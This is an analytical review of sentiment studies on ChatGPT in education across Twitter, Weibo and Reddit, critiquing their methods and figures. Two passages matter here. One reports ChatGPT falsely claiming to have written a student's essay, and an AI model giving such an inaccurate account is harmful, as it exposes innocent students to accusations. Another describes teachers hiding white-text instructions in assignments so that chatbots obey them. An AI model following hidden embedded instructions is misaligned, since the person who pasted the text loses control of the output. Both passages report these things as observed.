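*ChatGPT in education: A discourse analysis of worries and concerns on social media* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) covers 247,484 English tweets, including replies and retweets, posted from 1 December 2022 to 31 March 2023. Each contained "ChatGPT" and one of 14 education terms, such as "student", "homework" or "exam". An updated version of Twitter-RoBERTa labelled 28.4% of the tweets positive, 51.6% neutral and 20.0% negative.

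Of the 84,828 original tweets, 31.0% were positive and 18.9% were negative. For the rest, the figures work out to 27.0% and 20.6%. People seem to have been slightly more likely to be negative when sharing or replying to tweets than when writing their own.

The team then matched the peaks in the daily counts to events. Negative tweets rose around 4 December as teachers worried about cheating, and again in January, when schools announced bans and ChatGPT passed law and business school exams. The release of GPT-4, a more capable model for ChatGPT, brought a burst of positive tweets on 14 March. The team connects the largest negative peak, on 28 March, with an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause in the development of powerful AI. The signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

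The letter had little to do with schools, but one of the search terms was "learning", which also picks up "machine learning", and "school" and "class" appear in many tweets unrelated to teaching. Li and colleagues excluded clusters of irrelevant negative tweets from their analysis of concerns, but they used the full collection for the overall sentiment trend. The worst day in that trend may therefore mostly reflect negative sentiment about AI in general, rather than about ChatGPT in education.

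The team divided the 16,011 original negative tweets into 200 topics and grouped those by hand into broader categories. The main concerns changed with the news. Early tweets were about disruption to education and the loss of skills, and the New York ban turned attention to policy. After ChatGPT passed an MBA exam, some users wondered what a degree would still be worth. At the end of March, more of the discussion was about the software's limits.

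Some of these complaints came from people who did not object to using ChatGPT for schoolwork but wanted better access to it. One user was annoyed that it was at capacity when they needed help with homework. Another objected that a reported price of $42 a month would shut out students in poorer countries.

Li and colleagues also found more positive than negative tweets throughout the four months, which conflicts with the crossover on 5 January. Both teams collected English tweets about education from the same weeks, but they selected them differently and used different sentiment tools. Both found more negativity in January, but whether negative tweets outnumbered positive ones seems to depend on the method.

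The match between peaks and events is suggestive at best, because the researchers looked for news after seeing the peaks and would have found some in any busy week. A stronger test would be to list the events in advance and compare the days after them with ordinary days from the same part of term.

Gonda and Park (2026), in *Charting the ChatGPT landscape*, studied a narrower group, Twitter users in research and academia. They analysed 84,706 sentences from November 2022 to June 2023 with aspect-based sentiment analysis, which rates the feeling toward a particular thing in a sentence and so comes closer to measuring stance than rating the whole tweet does. They found strong sentiments about policy debates, data security and changes in research practice. Their causal analysis linked shifts in sentiment to temporary restrictions on generative AI, new institutional policies and legislation.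 Similar events stand out in the wider education tweets.

### Invitations to webinars

Teerakapibal and Kusawat (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Integrating ChatGPT in Education*, found much more positive sentiment, with 42.2% of tweets positive, 44.4% neutral and 13.4% negative. They used the same hashtag dataset as Koonchanok and colleagues, up to the same date, and kept 13,339 tweets with education keywords. Because the two studies share this data, the result should not count as independent confirmation of Koonchanok and colleagues' findings.

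Both studies used the same family of classifier, so the software is unlikely to account for much of the gap between 13.4% and 20.0% negative. The tweets they analyzed differed, however. Li and colleagues searched for the word "ChatGPT", with or without a hashtag, and kept retweets. A hashtag helps strangers find a post, which matters more to someone selling a course than to a teacher complaining about essays.

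The topics fit this explanation. Invitations to webinars, workshops and podcasts made up 20.28% of the education tweets under the hashtag, and only 1.15% of them were negative, which is unsurprising for promotional posts. Without the invitations, the negative share would be about 16.5%, three points higher.

Sentiment varied among the other topics. Tweets about students using ChatGPT for assignments had the largest negative share and the smallest positive one. General use in school, the largest topic, was among the most positive. Teerakapibal and Kusawat also found that people in teaching and library occupations wrote the most positive tweets, at 49.08%, while natural and social scientists wrote the most negative, at 17.46%. However, teaching and library staff accounted for 38.05% of the event invitations, so some of their positive tweets were probably publicity.

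Zhong, Lian and colleagues analysed 33,456 tweets about ChatGPT in education and found 42.1% positive, 39.6% neutral and 18.3% negative (*Affordances, constraints, and implications of ChatGPT in education from a social-ecological perspective*). The positive share is almost the same as in the hashtag file, but the negative share is five percentage points higher.

### University staff in February

Mamo, Crompton and colleagues (2024), in *Higher Education Faculty Perceptions of ChatGPT and the Influencing Factors*, found even less criticism. They searched for tweets with both #ChatGPT and #highered between 30 November 2022 and 30 April 2023, and analysed 2,115 after cleaning. VADER classified 40% as positive, 51% as neutral and 9% as negative. Two researchers coded a fifth of the tweets by hand, and the team reports 90% agreement with VADER.

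Before cleaning, the collection held 234 tweets from December and 1,478 from January. More than a quarter of the January tweets, 396, were from 5 January, in the week of the New York ban. The monthly count then fell every month, to 496 in April.

The monthly averages for positive sentiment do not fit an initial enthusiasm that wore off:

| Month | Average positive sentiment |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 0.906 |
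| January 2023 | 1.082 |
| February 2023 | 1.296 |
| March 2023 | 1.097 |
| April 2023 | 1.110 |

The scores exceed +1, the maximum for ordinary VADER scores, so they probably come from a count of positive words. They are useful for little beyond comparing months. December was the lowest point, and January was higher despite the publicity about bans. Mamo and colleagues suggest that excitement rose, was tempered as academics explored the tool, and returned as they gained confidence. The early part of that account is plausible, but the evidence for the return is a rise of 0.013 between March and April, which could easily be noise.

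The researchers doubt that the 9% is representative. They expect academics who use Twitter to be more interested in technology than their colleagues, and think critics may be expressing their views elsewhere. Using the hashtags also doesn't prove that someone teaches at a university. One of the tweets used to illustrate fear, "Universities fear a cheating epidemic", reads like a news headline, and someone who shares a headline like that may be frightened, amused or just passing it on.

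The main results for tweets look like this side by side:

| Study | Subject | Posts | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koonchanok and colleagues | All ChatGPT tweets with the hashtag | 314,645 | 35.3% | 45.8% | 18.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Education | 247,484 | 28.4% | 51.6% | 20.0% |
| Teerakapibal and Kusawat | Education, with the hashtag | 13,339 | 42.2% | 44.4% | 13.4% |
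| Mamo and colleagues | Higher education, with two hashtags | 2,115 | 40% | 51% | 9% |

The negative shares in the table are not directly comparable with the 32% of education tweets that Haque and colleagues labelled negative in the first week of December, so they don't show that criticism collapsed. Haque and colleagues read their tweets, while the studies in the table relied mainly on software, and XLM-T found fewer negative tweets than human readers did. The negative share in these samples was also smaller when the hashtag requirements were stricter, which reflects how the researchers searched.

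### Did GPT-4 improve the mood?

GPT-4's clear release date makes it a good test of whether a better product changes opinion. In education, a stronger model could have improved opinion or worsened it, because it explains algebra better but also writes a better essay for a student who has done no work.

*Last Week with ChatGPT* (Tian, Tong and colleagues, 2023) made the most direct comparison, using 145,219 posts about ChatGPT on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. It split the posts into two periods, 30 November 2022 to 14 March 2023 and 15 March to 4 May 2023. China restricts access to ChatGPT, so many of the people discussing it may have known it only from videos and news.

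There were 6,076 posts with the keyword "education" before the release and 2,951 after it. The negative share fell from 15% to 12.2% and the positive share rose from 2.3% to 4.4%, both statistically significant changes. The neutral share, 82.7% before the release, hardly moved. Negative posts still outnumbered positive ones by nearly three to one after the release.

Tian and colleagues interpret the neutral majority of posts as hesitation about ChatGPT in education, but a neutral tone is weak evidence of hesitation. The writer of their example of a neutral post about exams doesn't sound very hesitant and just wants to know whether they can use ChatGPT to answer the questions.

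Positive sentiment grew most in posts about homework, where the positive share rose from 4.7% to 17.9%. The negative share did not change significantly. In posts about exams and cheating, the negative share fell from 41.9% to 23.7%. The researchers suggest that people had become more familiar with ChatGPT and that schools had begun to use detection tools.

The keyword counts offer a duller explanation for the fall in the exam group. Posts with the word "cheating" dropped from 1,569 to 138, while posts with "examination" only dropped from 1,921 to 1,325. If no post contained both words, cheating posts made up 45% of the group before GPT-4 and 9% afterwards. Suppose that 70% of cheating posts and 19% of examination posts were negative in both periods. The negative share of the whole group would then be:

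before: 0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 19% ≈ 42%

after: 0.09 × 70% + 0.91 × 19% ≈ 24%

These figures match the published ones almost exactly, with no change in how people felt about exams or cheating. The 70% and 19% are assumptions, chosen to test whether the change of subject alone could explain the drop in negative posts. It could, but finding out whether it did would require published sentiment figures for each keyword.

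More than three-quarters of the 24,647 users who posted in the later period were new to the collection. The 5,780 who had also posted in the earlier period could serve as a small panel.

The evidence for a lasting effect is even weaker on Twitter. Li and colleagues found a burst of positive tweets on the day GPT-4 was released, but their largest negative peak came two weeks later. Positive sentiment in the higher education tweets was lower in March than in February. The rough calculation from the two versions of the hashtag study splits the tweets at 17 March, three days after the release, and gives a fall in the negative share from 20.1% to 17.5%. That fits an improvement due to GPT-4 and a slow decline that had begun in January equally well. GPT-4 prompted positive tweets for a few days, but nobody has yet shown that it changed people's attitude to AI in education.

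### The rest of 2023

The hashtag study ends in June 2023, too early to show whether the decline in negative tweets lasted. In *Sentiment Analysis of Public Perceptions on ChatGPT and Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, Khan and Celik (2026) classified over a million English posts about ChatGPT and generative AI on Twitter (now X) from November 2022 to December 2023. They found that 61.2% were positive, 18.5% neutral and 20.3% negative.

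The positive share started high, fell to a low around mid-2023 and recovered to close to its early level by the end of the year. Khan and Celik associate the low with greater scrutiny and concern about misinformation and ethics, and the recovery with wider use, system updates and new regulation, but they did not test these explanations.

The dip is hard to reconcile with the hashtag study, in which the share of positive tweets rose 2.18 points by June. But Demirel, Kahraman-Gokalp and Gündüz (2025), who analyzed 1.1 million tweets with location data from December 2022 to 1 June 2023 in *From Optimism to Concern*, also found early optimism followed by growing anxiety about privacy, cybersecurity and misuse. Two large collections therefore suggest that sentiment cooled in the first half of 2023, while the hashtag study suggests that it warmed slightly, with far less criticism.

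The findings may conflict partly because the classifiers label neutral posts differently. Only 18.5% of the million posts were labeled neutral, compared with 45.79% of those under the hashtag. If the language of the whole discussion became flatter, a classifier that counts mildly friendly posts as positive would record a drop in positive sentiment, while one that already counts them as neutral would record little change. Testing this explanation would require running both classifiers on the same posts.

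Khan and Celik also compared average sentiment in the first three months with the last three, and found it significantly higher at the end (t = −4.52, p = 0.011). The test uses monthly scores, so it compares only three numbers with three others, regardless of how many posts each month contains. The first month, November 2022, includes only one day on which ChatGPT was available. The result is therefore weak evidence that people had become more favourable since the launch, but it does make a large, lasting drop by the end of 2023 unlikely in this collection.

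The 98% accuracy that Khan and Celik report for their classifier also calls for some caution. The best program that Koonchanok and colleagues tried found only about two-thirds of the labels that human readers had given. The measures differ slightly, but the gap is so large that Khan and Celik's test posts were probably much easier to classify than ordinary tweets.

The paper reports sentiment on education topics but gives no separate trend for education. Posts about personalised learning, access to help and support for teachers were mostly positive, while posts about plagiarism were strongly negative. The recovery in sentiment in late 2023 may have included education, or it may have come entirely from people pleased with ChatGPT at work.

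### How January and June fit together

Education tweets could turn negative in January while tweets about ChatGPT as a whole became less negative by June, partly because education was a small share of the total. The 13,339 education tweets that Teerakapibal and Kusawat found were about 4% of the cleaned hashtag collection. If a dispute over school bans, for example, had raised the negative share among education tweets by 20 points in some month, the overall figure would have risen by less than one point.

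Promotion may also have diluted the criticism. Bland publicity, such as lists of tools and links to articles, fits the growth in neutral tweets better than cheerful announcements do. Suppose the only change after December was the addition of cheerful announcements, and 1.15% of them were negative, as with event invitations. To lower the negative share from 21.75% to 13.94%, they would have had to make up 38% of all tweets by June, which is a lot. They would also have raised the positive share by far more than the observed 2.18 points, because invitations were the most positive of the education topics.

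A researcher could test this with the existing file by removing tweets that advertise something and recalculating the monthly figures. They could also compare the first ten days of June with the first ten days of every other month, and estimate the trend with the mix of topics held constant. Because the file includes user names, they could check whether people who tweeted in both December and May had become less negative in their tweets. The file cannot show whether critics who stopped posting had changed their minds about ChatGPT or were still complaining without the hashtag.

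## Reddit's students and teachers, November 2022 to April 2026

The large Twitter collections end in 2023. Most of the evidence for later years comes from Reddit, a discussion site made up of forums called subreddits, each with its own subject and volunteer moderators. Users write under pseudonyms, vote posts up or down and reply in threads. Subreddit names begin with "r/", as in r/Professors, which is for university teachers, and r/Teachers, which is mainly for school staff.

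### The first months

Students and teachers on Reddit argued about cheating from the start. *Reacting to generative AI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers students and faculty in higher education forums during the launch period. Yüce and colleagues, who cite the study, report that 47.7% of threads about AI in academic life discussed academic integrity. Both students and faculty doubted detection software. Faculty also wrote about students using AI, while students, whose grades a wrong result could lower, wrote about false accusations.

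Staudt Willet and Na (2024) found that discussions of ChatGPT in the six largest education forums shared a focus on students and AI but differed in emotional tone and in how analytically people wrote. A study's overall picture of opinion on Reddit therefore depends partly on which forums it includes.

### A quarter of a million posts and comments

Yüce and colleagues downloaded all of the posts and comments made in 26 education forums between November 2022 and April 2026, about 22.4 million in total. They kept the 270,929 (1.2%) that contained the word "AI" or the name of a tool such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grammarly or Turnitin. The language model Llama 3.3 then checked those with the weakest link to the subject, such as those that matched only on "AI", and the team removed 17,707 as irrelevant. The findings are based on the remaining 253,222 posts and comments.

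Three forums supply 47% of these records: r/Professors (25%), r/Teachers (14%) and r/UniUK (8%), a forum about British universities. In a sample of 583 posts that passed the filtering, one human reader thought that 10% did not really engage with generative AI in education, and another put the share at 26%. One appendix still contains an editing note about three record counts that don't add up.

The 17 themes fall into five clusters. Academic integrity is the largest, with 37.1% of records. It covers AI detection and false accusations, enforcement of misconduct rules, personal stories of being accused, and ways to recognise or disguise AI writing. Teaching accounts for 28.0%, anxiety about careers and degrees for 15.7%, and policy and general debate for 13.2%. The other 6.0% is about choosing tools, job applications and medical education.

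The most popular post in the collection, with 22,888 upvotes, came from a teacher who recommended hiding instructions in white text in an assignment. If a student pastes the whole assignment into a chatbot and hands in the result, the essay will follow the hidden instructions. Students wrote the most popular posts about AI detection, including one with 3,292 upvotes about original work that software had flagged as AI. A post urging people to stop talking about AI detection was also widely shared in student forums.

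The main worry varied by forum. Enforcement was the largest theme in r/Professors, with 22% of its AI records, and detection was the largest in r/UniUK (24%) and r/College (22%). In r/medicalschool and r/nursing, almost a third of the records were about careers, though some nurses were fairly relaxed. In a popular post, one user doubted that a department that couldn't "replace a 9.5yr old PC" would buy AI tools.

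Academic integrity's share was 47.7% in the study by Wu and colleagues and 37.1% in the one by Yüce and colleagues, but the gap does not represent a decline because the studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues counted every thread in which integrity came up, while Yüce and colleagues assigned each post or comment to its single dominant theme. A thread with 20 comments about essays and one about cheating would count fully in the 47.7% and hardly at all in the 37.1%.

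Yüce and colleagues also found four themes that earlier studies had not listed, including career anxiety, and suggest that these concerns emerged or grew as AI use matured. Their wider choice of forums may partly explain the new themes. Career anxiety is most prominent among nurses and medical students, so a study from any year that leaves out their forums is less likely to find it.

### Three phases of discussion

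To study change over time, the team calculated each theme's share of the discussion in every month, which gave 17 numbers for each of 42 months. They then used change-point detection, a statistical method that looks for dates that divide a series into stretches with a fairly steady mix. For each possible stretch, the method takes the average share of every theme and measures how far the individual months are from it:

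cost = sum over months and themes of (share − average share in the stretch)²

The best dates give the lowest total error. The team used one method that searches for the best combination of dates and another that finds the best single break, then looks for the next. Both require the user to set the number of breaks. When set to two, both methods placed the breaks in September 2023 and July 2024.

Yüce and colleagues call the months up to August 2023 the "detection crisis". AI detection and false accusations averaged 14.1% of the discussion, and talk of recognising or disguising AI writing peaked at 12.3%. They call September 2023 to June 2024 the "enforcement surge". Misconduct enforcement rose from 8.8% to 12.5% of the discussion, the largest shift of any theme at either break. People increasingly discussed what to do with suspected students, including what counts as evidence and how to handle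 appeals.

They call the period from July 2024 the "practical turn". Compared with the first phase, the share of discussion about everyday uses of AI, such as lesson plans and study help, rose by 2.1 percentage points. Redesigning assessments rose by 1.4 points and choosing tools by 1.1, while detection fell by 4.4. Everyday use reached 11.5% between July and September 2024, but enforcement rose to 15.1% in the next three months.

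Glessmer (2026) wrote in a blog post that the three phases matched her conversations with teachers and what she had seen on social media. This is some support from outside Reddit, although people easily recognise a pattern in their memories after reading a description of it.

Conflict gave way to use less than the name "practical turn" suggests. The team describes the 15.1% for enforcement as an increase of 2.7 points, so the previous level was about 12.4%, almost the same as in the enforcement surge. Detection and enforcement together made up 22.9% of the discussion in the first phase and about 22.1% in the third, though people talked less about whether software could identify AI writing and more about what to do with students suspected of using it.

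Detection made up 16.3% of the discussion in the last quarter of 2023, above its average during the "detection crisis", so it did not fade steadily after the first phase either.

### How firm are the dates?

The exact dates of the phases are probably less meaningful than they look. The team used a software package called ruptures, which by default considers only every fifth data point as a possible break. Searches for one to five breaks returned five different dates: April 2023, September 2023, February 2024, July 2024 and December 2024. All five are a multiple of five months after November 2022. The chance of this by accident is about 1 in 3,000.

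The search was therefore probably limited to eight dates, so the real shifts may have come a month or two before or after the published ones. The agreement between the two methods is also less impressive, because eight dates allow only 28 possible pairs. One phase begins in September, with the new school year, but this may be a coincidence.

A third method, called PELT, decides for itself how many breaks to make. It adds a break only if this lowers the cost by more than a fixed penalty. With penalties from 5 to 50, it found no breaks at all, which Yüce and colleagues interpret as a sign of gradual drift. However, the penalties may simply have been too high. If the shares are written as fractions, so that 14.1% is 0.141, the squared differences are tiny. The published shifts between the first phase (10 months) and the third (22 months) give a saving of roughly

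(10 × 22 / 32) × (0.044² + 0.036² + 0.021² + 0.014² + 0.011²) ≈ 0.03.

PELT will not add a break that saves only 0.03 when the penalty is 5. If the team had used percentages instead, the saving would have been about 270, and PELT would probably have found a break at every penalty. Its failure to find one is therefore weak evidence about whether the change was gradual or sudden.

The academic calendar could account for part of the enforcement surge, but it can't explain all of it. Three of the first phase's ten months fall in June, July or August, compared with one of the second's ten, and teachers handle few misconduct cases in summer. If nobody discussed enforcement in summer and the term-time level stayed constant, a share of 12.5% in the second phase would imply 9.7% in the first, but the actual figure was 8.8%. People do discuss enforcement in summer, so the calendar probably explains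 much less of the surge than this calculation suggests.

Enforcement probably did become a bigger subject after the first phase. Its share of the discussion rose by 3.7 points, and a change in which forums were busiest is unlikely to account for all of that. Enforcement makes up 22% of the AI discussion in r/Professors and about 9% elsewhere. For this difference alone to produce the rise, r/Professors' share of all records would have had to grow by about 28 points, which is more than its entire average share.

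The evidence for a shift toward practical discussion is weaker. Discussion of everyday use peaked in July to September 2024, mostly during the holidays, and discussion of enforcement returned in the autumn term. Comparing each autumn with the previous one would be more informative than comparing summer with autumn.

Detection and enforcement are also hard to separate. The two annotators often disagreed about individual themes, and 28% of their substantive disagreements were among detection, enforcement and personal stories of misconduct. A teacher's post about a flagged essay and the student's denial could reasonably fit any of the three. However, detection was by far the most stable theme when the team refitted the topic model without the irrelevant records, so its decline is probably not due to how the model sorted the posts.

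### A peak from before ChatGPT

Detection and false accusations peaked at a 21.6% share in November 2022. ChatGPT was available on only one day of that month, though Yüce and colleagues place the peak "immediately after ChatGPT's launch".

Older discussions of plagiarism are a more likely explanation. The search terms included Turnitin, Grammarly and QuillBot, which students already knew before ChatGPT as tools for plagiarism checks, grammar and paraphrasing. A student's post from early November 2022 about a high Turnitin similarity score, for example, would have matched the filter. The topic model would probably have assigned it to AI detection, since that theme's most typical words include "turnitin", "plagiarism", "flagged" and "grammarly".

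The relevance check would not have caught the mistake. The team assumed that any post naming a tool was relevant, except for the ambiguous "LLM", so Llama never checked posts that mentioned Turnitin. The check removed only 0.4% of the records in the detection theme, compared with 6.5% overall. Few posts discussed AI before the launch, so a modest number of posts about plagiarism software could easily make up a fifth of the month's records.

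Leaving out November lowers the first phase's average for detection from 14.1% to about 13.3%, if the team gave each month equal weight. The theme still declines by the third phase, but the peak should not count as evidence of panic in the first days after the launch. Data from before the launch could resolve whether it was. *Reddit discussions on generative AI in education dataset* (Kumarage, 2026) contains posts from 320 education forums from September 2022 to October 2025, including almost three months before ChatGPT.

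### The mood of the forums

Yüce and colleagues classified 64.2% of records as negative and 29.0% as positive. The median sentiment score was −0.29, and 13 of the 17 themes had a negative median.

These percentages leave only 6.8% for neutral records, which is very low for this kind of classifier. The team does not state its cut-offs, but it probably counted almost every score below zero as negative, even if "neutral" was the most likely label. A post with probabilities of 0.12 for positive, 0.47 for neutral and 0.41 for negative would score −0.29, the same as the median. Many of the negative records may therefore be only mildly negative, and the forums may have been less angry overall than 64.2% suggests.

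The differences between themes are large:

| Theme | Share of records | Median sentiment score | Comments per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline reactions to AI | 8.7% | −0.61 | 37.5 |
| Misconduct enforcement | 12.1% | −0.56 | 35.5 |
| Personal misconduct stories | 7.8% | −0.45 | 24.9 |
| Detection and false accusations | 10.8% | −0.41 | 17.1 |
| AI replacing jobs | 0.9% | −0.41 | 8.0 |
| Redesign of assessments | 5.5% | −0.14 | 22.7 |
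| Degrees and graduate study | 4.5% | +0.13 | 4.4 |
| Everyday use and help-seeking | 8.4% | +0.14 | 10.6 |
| Choosing AI tools | 4.3% | +0.17 | 4.7 |

Frontline reactions are short, emotional comments about AI in the classroom, often by school teachers. They were the most negative group and got the most replies. People asking how to use AI for a lesson plan or a study guide were slightly positive on average. Posts about choosing tools had a positive score, but it should be treated with some caution because many of them came from marketers promoting their own software.

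Across the 17 themes, those with more negative sentiment tended to get more comments per post (rank correlation ρ = −0.72). A value of −1 would mean that the themes ranked in the same order for negativity and for comments per post. Yüce and colleagues suggest that people reply when they have a personal stake, which would explain why accusations get long threads while the general fear of AI replacing jobs gets short ones.

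Differences between forums may also explain some of the correlation. Across all subjects, r/Professors has about 27 comments per post, while r/gradadmissions, where people discuss applications to graduate programmes, has about one comment for every two posts. Most AI posts in r/gradadmissions belong to the positive theme about degrees, so that theme would have short threads even if mood had no effect on replies. A better test would compare positive and negative posts within the same forum.

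Long threads also affect the overall sentiment score, which measures the mood of what people wrote. Comments make up 87% of the records that matched the filter, and each one counts as much as a post, so a bad-tempered argument with 35 replies affects the median far more than a question about software with four.

### Did the practical turn improve the mood?

Yüce and colleagues conclude that people moved from panic about detection to more practical questions. The paper has no sentiment figures by phase, so it doesn't show whether the forums also became more positive.

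The published figures do allow a rough estimate of how much the change of subjects alone would have affected the mood. Suppose that the sentiment of each theme stayed the same and only the shares changed between the first phase and the third:

| Theme | Change in share (points) | Typical score | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and false accusations | −4.4 | −0.41 | +0.018 |
| Misconduct enforcement | about +3.6 | −0.56 | −0.020 |
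| Everyday use and help-seeking | +2.1 | +0.14 | +0.003 |
| Redesign of assessments | +1.4 | −0.14 | −0.002 |
| Choosing AI tools | +1.1 | +0.17 | +0.002 |
| All other themes | −3.8 | −0.29 | +0.011 |

The total is about +0.012 on a scale from −1 to +1, so hardly anyone reading the forums would notice it. The estimate treats medians as averages and assumes the other themes had the median sentiment of the whole collection. If they were as negative as the most negative theme, the total would be only +0.024. The decline in detection raises average sentiment, but the growth of enforcement, a more negative theme, cancels that out.

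The practical turn could therefore have happened with almost no change in mood. Sentiment may have improved or worsened within themes, for example if teachers became less upset about enforcement as they gained experience. The team's released data should make it possible to check. According to the paper, each record includes a date, forum, theme, sentiment score and a consistent code for each author. Monthly averages would take a few minutes to calculate, and the codes would make it possible to follow people who posted in both 2023 and 2025.

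### Teachers and students in the same threads

Yüce and colleagues also used Llama to infer each author's role from up to five of their posts or comments. It labelled 46,907 authors as students and 35,466 as faculty, which here includes school teachers and teaching assistants. Two people who checked 200 authors agreed with Llama on 57% and 63% of them, and with each other on 73%. Small differences between students and faculty should therefore not carry much weight.

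Only 17.4% of threads included both teachers and students, and almost a third of these were about detection or enforcement. Among the mixed threads where the team could identify the first poster's role, students started 68.4% overall and 79.2% of those about detection. A typical mixed thread about detection therefore begins with a student who has a problem, and teachers answer.

Threads with both students and faculty had a median of six records, compared with three for threads with only faculty and two for those with only students. Longer threads have more chances to include both groups, so this difference doesn't show that disagreement between them keeps a conversation going. If 80% of a forum's participants are faculty and the rest are students, a thread with two random participants includes both groups 32% of the time, and a thread with six does so 74% of the time.

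The two groups' sentiment in these threads was nearly identical, with a median of −0.373 for faculty and −0.369 for students. Students were slightly more negative than faculty about detection (−0.467 and −0.431). The gap was largest on everyday use of AI, where students were about neutral (+0.016) and faculty were more negative (−0.117). These figures exclude threads where only one group was present, so they may miss much of what teachers say about students when no students are around, and vice versa.

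### High-school forums

The main study of high schools is *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2026), whose first author, Parth Gaba, lists a high school in San Jose as his affiliation. Gaba and De Cristofaro analysed 3,789 Reddit posts and comments from January 2023 to October 2024, using GPT-4 to label each one for emotions and for views on learning, cheating and AI detectors.

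Negative emotion appeared in 66.3% of posts and concerns about academic integrity in 55.9%, while only 10.5% reported that AI had helped someone learn. But the search terms included "AI cheating", "AI detector" and "Turnitin AI", and nothing equally specific about tutoring or lesson plans, so the integrity figure is probably too high for the discussion of AI in these forums as a whole.

GPT-4, which served as the relevance filter, judged 66.7% of posts relevant in what the paper describes as a random sample of 150 candidates, but it kept only 36.3% of all 10,435 candidates. A random sample of this size should be within about eight points of the full result, so either the sample was not random or something about the filter changed.

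Negative emotion appeared in 76.6% of posts about detectors, compared with 63.4% of other posts. The gap was 19.4 points in student forums and 10.3 in the teachers' forum. Counting only each author's first post reduced the overall gap from 13.2 points to 10.8, so it does not come only from a few people complaining repeatedly.

One student's teacher asked ChatGPT whether it had written the student's essay, and it said yes. The student then had to explain to several teachers and school board members how such software works. Some teachers also dismissed detectors, and one compared them to "dowsing rods".

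Gaba and De Cristofaro conclude that detectors cause measurable emotional harm, and that students bear more of it than teachers. The posts are evidence that this harm happens, but the percentages can't establish how often, because people rarely post on Reddit when a detector correctly clears their essay. The difference between students and teachers is also uncertain because only 204 posts came from student forums, compared with 2,769 from r/Teachers.

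Posts in the teachers' forum were more likely than posts in student forums to say or imply that AI harms learning (55.2% versus 39.7%), and also more likely to say or imply that it helps (32.2% versus 12.8%). Gaba and De Cristofaro call this "dual framing" and describe teachers as weighing trade-offs. But only 7.4% of teachers' posts mentioned both harm and help, while about 48% mentioned only harm and 25% only help. The figures therefore mostly show teachers disagreeing with each other, or at least emphasising different things in different posts.

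Nearly half of the student posts took no position on whether AI affects learning. Many were about grades, accusations and how to avoid trouble. Hope or excitement appeared in 17.7% of student posts and 32.1% of teacher posts. The student figure may understate enthusiasm, because a student who is happily using ChatGPT for homework has little reason to write about it in a public forum.

The study reports totals for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether the mood changed. The number of posts followed a strong seasonal pattern, falling sharply in July and August of both years. The high points included April 2023, April 2024 and October 2024.

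### Beyond the education forums

Reddit as a whole was more favourable to generative AI than its education forums. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) examined Reddit discussions of generative AI across all subjects from November 2022 to June 2025. Trust moderately outweighed distrust throughout, with shifts around major releases. Personal experience was the most common reason for either attitude. According to Drexel University's summary of the research, *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, the team also sorted the Reddit users into ten groups, one of which combined educators with other knowledge workers.

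A teacher may trust ChatGPT to write a good essay and be unhappy for that reason, so trust doesn't always mean positive sentiment. Still, Reddit users expressed trust more often than distrust when they discussed AI in general, which suggests that the site's general tone can't fully explain the negative mood in its education forums. The overall balance also didn't shift from early trust to later distrust.

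ChatGPT could also have changed what people post on Reddit. If students started taking their practical questions to a chatbot, complaints would make up a larger share of the remaining posts, and average sentiment would fall. In *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?*, Koonchanok looked for such a change in forums about the SAT, an American university entrance test. Students' requests to each other for explanations did not fall immediately after ChatGPT's launch. A slower decline remains possible, especially as chatbots got better at mathematics.

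Sentiment also varies by platform. *Public Perceptions of Generative AI*, by Liao and Lee, compared Reddit with two question-and-answer sites, the Chinese site Zhihu and the American site Quora. Sentiment was polarised on Zhihu, where people discussed personalised learning, content creation and ethics, and mostly positive on Quora, where business and technical learning were more prominent. The two sites differ in language, users and subjects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of each.

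Two further Chinese studies focus on education. *Intelligent education* analysed more than 40,000 comments from the video sites Bilibili and Douyin and the microblogging site Weibo. Its four main themes included careers and the development of schools, so some of the worries on Reddit have counterparts in China. *Transforming Education in the AI Era* (2025) identified six topics in Chinese public discussion of AI-generated content in education. Both studies measured sentiment with SnowNLP, a program whose standard model was trained mainly on shopping reviews, so it may be less accurate on parents' worries about school than on customers' complaints.

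Recently published studies can describe old opinions. *Stakeholders’ discourse on generative AI in higher education* (Tafesse, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, analysed 233,000 tweets. A random sample of 500 dated from December 2022 to June 2023, with January 2023 the most common month. The sample also suggests that few school teachers or students took part in the early discussion on Twitter. Academics wrote 14.3% of the sampled tweets, while people identifiable as school teachers wrote 1% and students wrote 0.6%, or three tweets.

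## Whether the Twitter and Reddit results can be compared

Koonchanok and colleagues rated 18.9% of tweets about ChatGPT as negative, while Yüce and colleagues rated 64.2% of posts and comments in Reddit's education forums as negative. This gap of 45 percentage points makes an early shock look plausible. But the studies cover different periods and also differ in platform, search terms and classifier, and any of these three could produce a gap even if opinions had not changed.

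The gap has two parts:

later Reddit − early Twitter = (later Reddit − early Reddit) + (early Reddit − early Twitter)

The gap between the Twitter and Reddit results is the change over time on one platform, which the shock claim is about, plus the difference between platforms and methods in the same months. Yüce and colleagues give no sentiment figure for early Reddit, so the whole gap could come from differences between platforms and methods. Their 64.2% is also an average that includes the months after the launch, so it doesn't cover only the later period.

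### The end of free Twitter data

A later Twitter sample would help separate the effect of time from that of the platform, but Twitter made such samples very hard to get. In February 2023 it announced that it would end free use of its API, which researchers used to download posts in bulk. According to BetaNews' *Twitter delays the rollout of paid API access yet again* (2023), the company told academics that month that they would lose free access too. Twitter published its prices on 29 March, and Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing...* (2023) reported that they would take effect by the end of April.

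A researcher could now download 10,000 tweets a month for $100. At that rate, collecting the 16.8 million tweets that Fütterer and colleagues gathered from a two-month period would take 140 years. The larger plans started at $42,000 a month. *Delete Twitter data, or pay $42K/month, company tells academics* (9to5Mac, 2023) reports that in May Twitter told academics to delete the data they already had unless they paid for one of these larger plans.

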